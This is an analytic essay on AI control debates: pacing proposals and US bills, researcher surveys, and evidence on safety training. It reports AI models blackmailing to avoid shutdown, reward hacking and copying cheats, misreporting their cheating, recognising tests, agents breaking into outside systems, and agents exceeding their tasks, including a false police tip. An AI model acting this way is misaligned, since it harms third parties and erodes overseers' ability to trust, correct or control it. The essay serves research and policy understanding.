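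Narayanan and Kapoor have said where their view stops applying. In late 2025, they published a list of points on which they and members of the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo, agree. Both sides accepted that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to do nearly everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Much of their disagreement with the pessimists is therefore about whether such systems will arrive soon.

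### Amodei's proposals

Engineering can't keep AI under control if companies don't use the safeguards or leave no time for them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for a slowdown to give risk prevention "time to keep up". In a July open letter, employees of several AI companies had asked for help with pacing.

Amodei's November essay outlines what a law might require. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

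Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The delay would give evaluators time to examine each model before it influenced its successor.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement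 took off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Lifland has estimated how much time each measure would gain. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. For the waiting periods, they assume that a company complies throughout.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
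| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland puts the benefit of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He still supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. A delay of a few months would help if researchers needed time to finish testing a particular model, but it would make little difference if the basic science was many years away.

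Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei simply asserts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger systems. Amodei's measures can't settle that disagreement, because an evaluator can report that a company lacks a safe method but can't supply one.

### Three bills in Congress

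American legislators have written several of these ideas into bills, though none had become law by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

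| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

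The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals. It would allow the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which in practice could mean a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait", but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. It was also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though from just one Republican.

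In September, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for, at minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act falls short on binding government standards. The July version also fell short on state laws, since it would have overridden new ones on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models (Policy Gradients).

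Without waiting for Congress, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop this requirement more easily than it could repeal a law.

### China and "regulatory capture"

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to slowing down. "We can't pause," he said, because "the Chinese won't pause", and if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Amodei agrees in part, and one of his reasons for opposing a general pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect it by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, and they have already agreed to set up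 a hotline for AI incidents.

Whether that reply works depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, a 60 to 90 day wait would set an American company back a few months, and even a modest lead might be enough to absorb that. Lifland accepts that the much longer slowdown he wants would probably need China's agreement. Bessent's objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone than against the rules Amodei proposes. The objection also assumes that the country that gets ahead can control what it has built.

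David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Large AI companies could, for example, support expensive tests that new competitors can't afford. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

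AI companies don't need permission to act, and Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can take a small step alone. A large step is harder because rivals would carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas a law would bind them too. A company might sincerely ask for regulation for this reason, but one that wanted to shut out competitors could make the same argument.

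The companies' records give people reason to be suspicious. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Both complaints are that companies are trying to keep the rules weak, not that they want rules so strict that only the largest companies could meet them.

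Amodei answers some of this in his November essay. He says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that AI companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Those terms would put a burden on Anthropic too. Congress could also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable models, which would spare small companies, and by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. Legislators can adopt rules that bind Anthropic without trusting Amodei's motives.

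## How AI researchers divide on the question

AI researchers disagree about control partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together.

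Views fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that anyone can switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

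| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
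| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The three professions nearly agree that AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but differ much more on whether people could simply turn such an AI off. The safety researchers' averages are shaky because they come from about ten people at most, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

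The clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, and many people hold some from each. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought people overstate the risk, at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher might think a disaster unlikely and still want colleagues to work on preventing it.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about power relies on it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had "heard of" the concept, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard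 of it or knew only the name.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Some of the results are consistent with this. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate the risks was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

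Even a strong correlation would not show the cause, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read safety papers. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with technical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works. Some respondents had a different reason for not worrying, as 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

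Field ran a small experiment on this. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. A few minutes of reading also doesn't give someone real knowledge of a field.

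Half the respondents expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although most didn't know the term for the idea. So people can accept a central claim of safety research without having read any of it. Respondents who were less familiar with safety research also tended to be less concerned, but nobody has shown that teaching researchers about it would worry them more.

### Asking for probabilities and asking about worries

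Two much larger surveys seem to contradict each other. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In that October 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in the summer of 2024. Only 3% mentioned AI taking over or causing a similar catastrophe.

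Both surveys are old. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that even the later one came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Grace and colleagues put the question about extinction in four ways:

| What researchers gave a probability for | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming AI can do every task better than people | 38% |
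| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| The same, with no time limit | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 51% |

The last wording is the only one that mentions control. It drew estimates four points higher than the question above it, which is odd because losing control is just one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could be chance, or naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The question covers only extinction through loss of control, so a researcher who expects people to lose control of some systems and then recover could honestly answer "close to zero".

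O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. These two categories were counted separately, which is why Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". An answer could count in more than one category, so between 4.0% and 7.4% of researchers, still a small minority, mentioned at least one of the two.

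The two surveys can both be right. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fake videos in the next election, because the videos already exist and extinction may be decades away. Someone who can name only one worry has to leave out the others, much as YouGov's respondents could pick only three likely causes of extinction. Asking for a probability doesn't measure how much someone worries about the risk.

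Researchers can also be both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought highly capable AI was more likely to lead to good long-run outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of them still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam,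 took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

The assumption about highly capable machines can't explain the high figures by itself, because the question that included it got the lowest result, 38%, and the three questions about extinction left it out. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* responding to critics that the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other.

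Dietterich's broader point is harder to answer. Researchers gave similar answers to four wordings of the question about extinction, but that doesn't show they would have raised the subject themselves. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers the chance to raise it, few did. Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a problem for any survey on this subject, which is that if people who find the questions silly don't answer, those who do will be more worried than the field as a whole. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared, but nobody can check the opinions of people who never replied.

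The 2023 survey's questions about the alignment problem are more useful for judging safety work. Grace and colleagues described one form of the problem, Stuart Russell's warning that a highly advanced AI could do exactly what it was asked and still not do what people wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

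When asked about safety research in general, 70% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers can hold both views if they think the public is afraid of the wrong things.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

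*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

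In interviews, academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but they also work with colleagues who expect rapid progress. The interviews can't show which factor matters more.

One professor expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research projects, and said "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems internal, where the public wouldn't see them. Their reasons included competition and the cost of computing power, which a company may prefer to use for its own research. If they are right, outsiders will have the least information about the systems that most need checking. Almost all the participants favoured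 rules requiring transparency, but they disagreed on whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response when a system crosses them.

These 25 people do not represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they found partly by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and partly through their own contacts. Researchers who have written about a danger are more likely than others to consider it urgent.

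### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

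The panel also considered a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
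|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. Two experts could agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be and still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of five, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. Some on the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could happen. Christiano similarly hopes that people will learn from early failures.

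The published results don't include a probability for loss of control. An "AI-related" catastrophe could start with an AI that disobeys everyone or with a terrorist using an AI that follows orders. For the smaller kind of event, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or mistakes that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

### Asking directly about loss of control

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes the most direct survey question about control. The 111 people who completed the survey work on national security. They were current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, and most had worked for the US government.

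Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%.

Yet a majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. The two answers are compatible if many respondents were thinking of losses of control that people could contain or survive. A respondent thinking of a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, such as the wiped database, could reasonably have answered 90%.

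Respondents also answered a question about whether human operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Nearly half (48%) said it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible, so at most 26% can have been confident that operators would manage it. The most common answer is close to Amodei's view that the risk depends on how carefully companies build and run their systems, though people who give it may expect companies to be careless.

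The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the incident can't have influenced the answers. A repeat of the survey might show more concern.

### Who answers, and who is missing

| Source | When | Invited | Answers used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 14% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | about 4% |
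| Field | published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | about 10% |
| Field and colleagues (interviews) | August–September 2025 | 182 | 25 | about 14% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | 350 | 111 | about 32% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited. The security survey had the highest response rate, perhaps because it paid $150 and recruited through professional networks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting this way also tends to find people who already think AI is an important policy issue.

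Sponsors can influence which questions a survey asks, though they don't choose the answers. Scientific American reports that the group behind the 2023 survey had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to human survival. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the security survey. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones, and their open question about worries was likely to produce results that supported this view.

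The larger surveys include few of the people closest to the most capable models. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, provides some evidence of what people in this underrepresented group think. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatures show that this worry is common inside the companies, but not what share of employees hold it, because the letter didn't record how many disagreed.

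Safety leaders are at the other extreme. At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 of them agreed to share their survey answers. Half gave a median date for AGI between about 2032 and 2037, a much narrower range than researchers in general gave in 2023. People who think AGI is a century away seldom work on preventing an AI takeover, so agreement among safety leaders is weak evidence that they are right.

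Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of the difference may come from the wording or from who answered. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few months for testing with people who want to end the work, and those two options drew different levels of support in Quinnipiac's poll of the public.

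### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers' long-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to do every job until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, taken only 14 months before. Estimates of the risk of extinction are probably no more stable, and nobody can get better at making them by checking past estimates against events.

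Surveys show that more than a fringe of AI researchers take extinction seriously and that most don't expect it. But surveys can't establish whether Yampolskiy's proof contains an error or whether a safeguard would work on a superintelligence. A good argument from one person should count for more on those questions than the median of 2,778 quick estimates.

Researchers' opinions deserve more weight when the question is close to their daily work and events will soon test the answer. Grace and colleagues asked researchers one such question, whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

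## How well safety work has done on today's models

Experiments on current models can show whether a safety method works, which surveys can't. Researchers can measure whether a method improves a model's behaviour, and whether the improvement carries over to situations the training did not cover. It is much harder to learn whether the method will work on stronger models, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares doubt most.

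### Teaching a model to give advice

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learned from company emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to the company's post *Teaching Claude why*.

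*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, the longer technical account) describes how Anthropic looked for training that would prevent this. The researchers tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three temptations: to blackmail someone, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Training the model on thousands of examples in which an AI resists a very similar temptation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better.

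| Extra training | Amount of text (million tokens, or word fragments) | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples, with reasoning about values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

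The last row is the most important. In the advice examples, the model only helped people think through a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. In the tests, the model faced a dilemma itself and could act on it. The training still carried over to the tests, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the method in the row above.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the examples and, as a final step, rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

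Training on close copies of a test also reduced misbehaviour only on that test, not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports in a short post that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on the copies, so later models' perfect scores are better evidence of safe behaviour.

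Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But this was a fairly gentle test, because that round rewarded harmless behaviour. A round that rewarded only finished work might have undone the benefit.

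These experiments are good evidence that safety training can do more than suppress the behaviour it targets. They don't show what a model would do with real power, and most used small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models get larger. They also don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

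### Who cheats, and why the rates differ so much

Training can reward cheating by accident, for example when a program passes an automatic check by a trick. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

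| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

How seriously a company takes safety can't explain the whole spread in cheating rates, because Google made both a model that cheated in 8% of runs and one that cheated in 63%. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

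Some of the difference between models may come from how carefully developers built their training tasks. A company that fixes faulty automatic checks will teach its models fewer ways to cheat, whether it does so for safety or because customers dislike agents that delete their files. The commercial motive helps, but it is weakest where cheating is hardest for customers to notice. Models may also differ in how well they understand what a user would object to, and a weaker model may take a shortcut because it can't do the task honestly.

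The American standards agency NIST warns that its counts of cheating show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. A model that cheats in ways the tool misses will appear to cheat less than it does.

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes raw ability a less likely explanation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reviews hacking tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concluded that training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect the rate.

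That is encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. But nobody can tell from finished products how much of the difference comes from safety work. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a given safety measure, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. Either way, a supervisor can't rely on a model's own report.

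Cheating on small tasks matters more if it spreads to other situations, a worry Cawley (2026) expresses in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Bad habits can therefore spread from one situation to another, as good habits did in the advice experiment.

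### Where good behaviour breaks down

Seven months after the advice experiment, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies how models work internally, so it sees many of the cases where training did not do what Anthropic wanted.

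The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The earlier work also contained a hint of the problem. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training was apparently tied partly to a character called Claude, so it worked less well when the model played someone else.

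Other agents can also undo good behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check and could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Vaid varied what was in the record:

- Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed.
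- Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.
- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

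An agent that sees a cheat succeed could reasonably conclude that the rules allow it, but this can't fully explain the copying, because agents also copied cheats that had failed. The experiments studied cheating on tests, not attempts to seize power, and Vaid did not compare agents with and without training like Anthropic's. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time and then puts them to work in groups. They are especially a problem for plans to hand safety research to large teams of AI agents, because one agent's shortcut could spread through the whole project.

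Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it thinks people are watching. Anthropic had to consider this possibility when Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Lindsey's team then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the test.

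Anthropic and AISI studied the same models, and both found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the others they compared and that newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from models recognizing the test. Safety work is succeeding if the cause is training, but if the models are recognizing the test, the problem may be no smaller and is now harder to see.

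Reading a model's written reasoning used to be one of the better ways to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team has therefore put less emphasis on its old aim of understanding neural networks completely, and now prioritises work that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity.

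### Failures that reached real people

In the best-known failure of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents had begun to escape from tests about two months earlier. OpenAI paused some development work after the break-in.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests run by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

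One of the four cases dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records. The company then searched about 481 million records, found no other case as serious, and told everyone affected.

People disagree about what these cases show. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The original explanation had some merit, since a system that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to worry about harming anyone. It is less persuasive for the AISI tests, where the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.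 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, the model pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases on its *Alignment* page, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal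 and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Ordinary users report failures too. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. The most common complaint was that an agent did more than its user had asked. About 41% of the reports described no real damage, and 3.4% described critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how often agents fail.

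The companies' responses fit Christiano's hope that people will learn from smaller failures. In each case people found out what had happened, and the companies or testers changed how they worked. The delays are less reassuring, because a company that takes seven months to notice a break-in by its own model is not yet well prepared to catch a system that hides what it does. Many of the changes also restrict what models can reach during tests without changing the models themselves. Restricting access is a sensible precaution, but customers want agents with internet access.

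### Low risk, mainly because of limited ability

Anthropic judges the danger from its own models in regular risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the corresponding risk from the models it had in mid-July one step higher, at "low".

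The August report supports that rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. It also says the argument could fail if, for example, models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes or their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

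In October, three METR researchers checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

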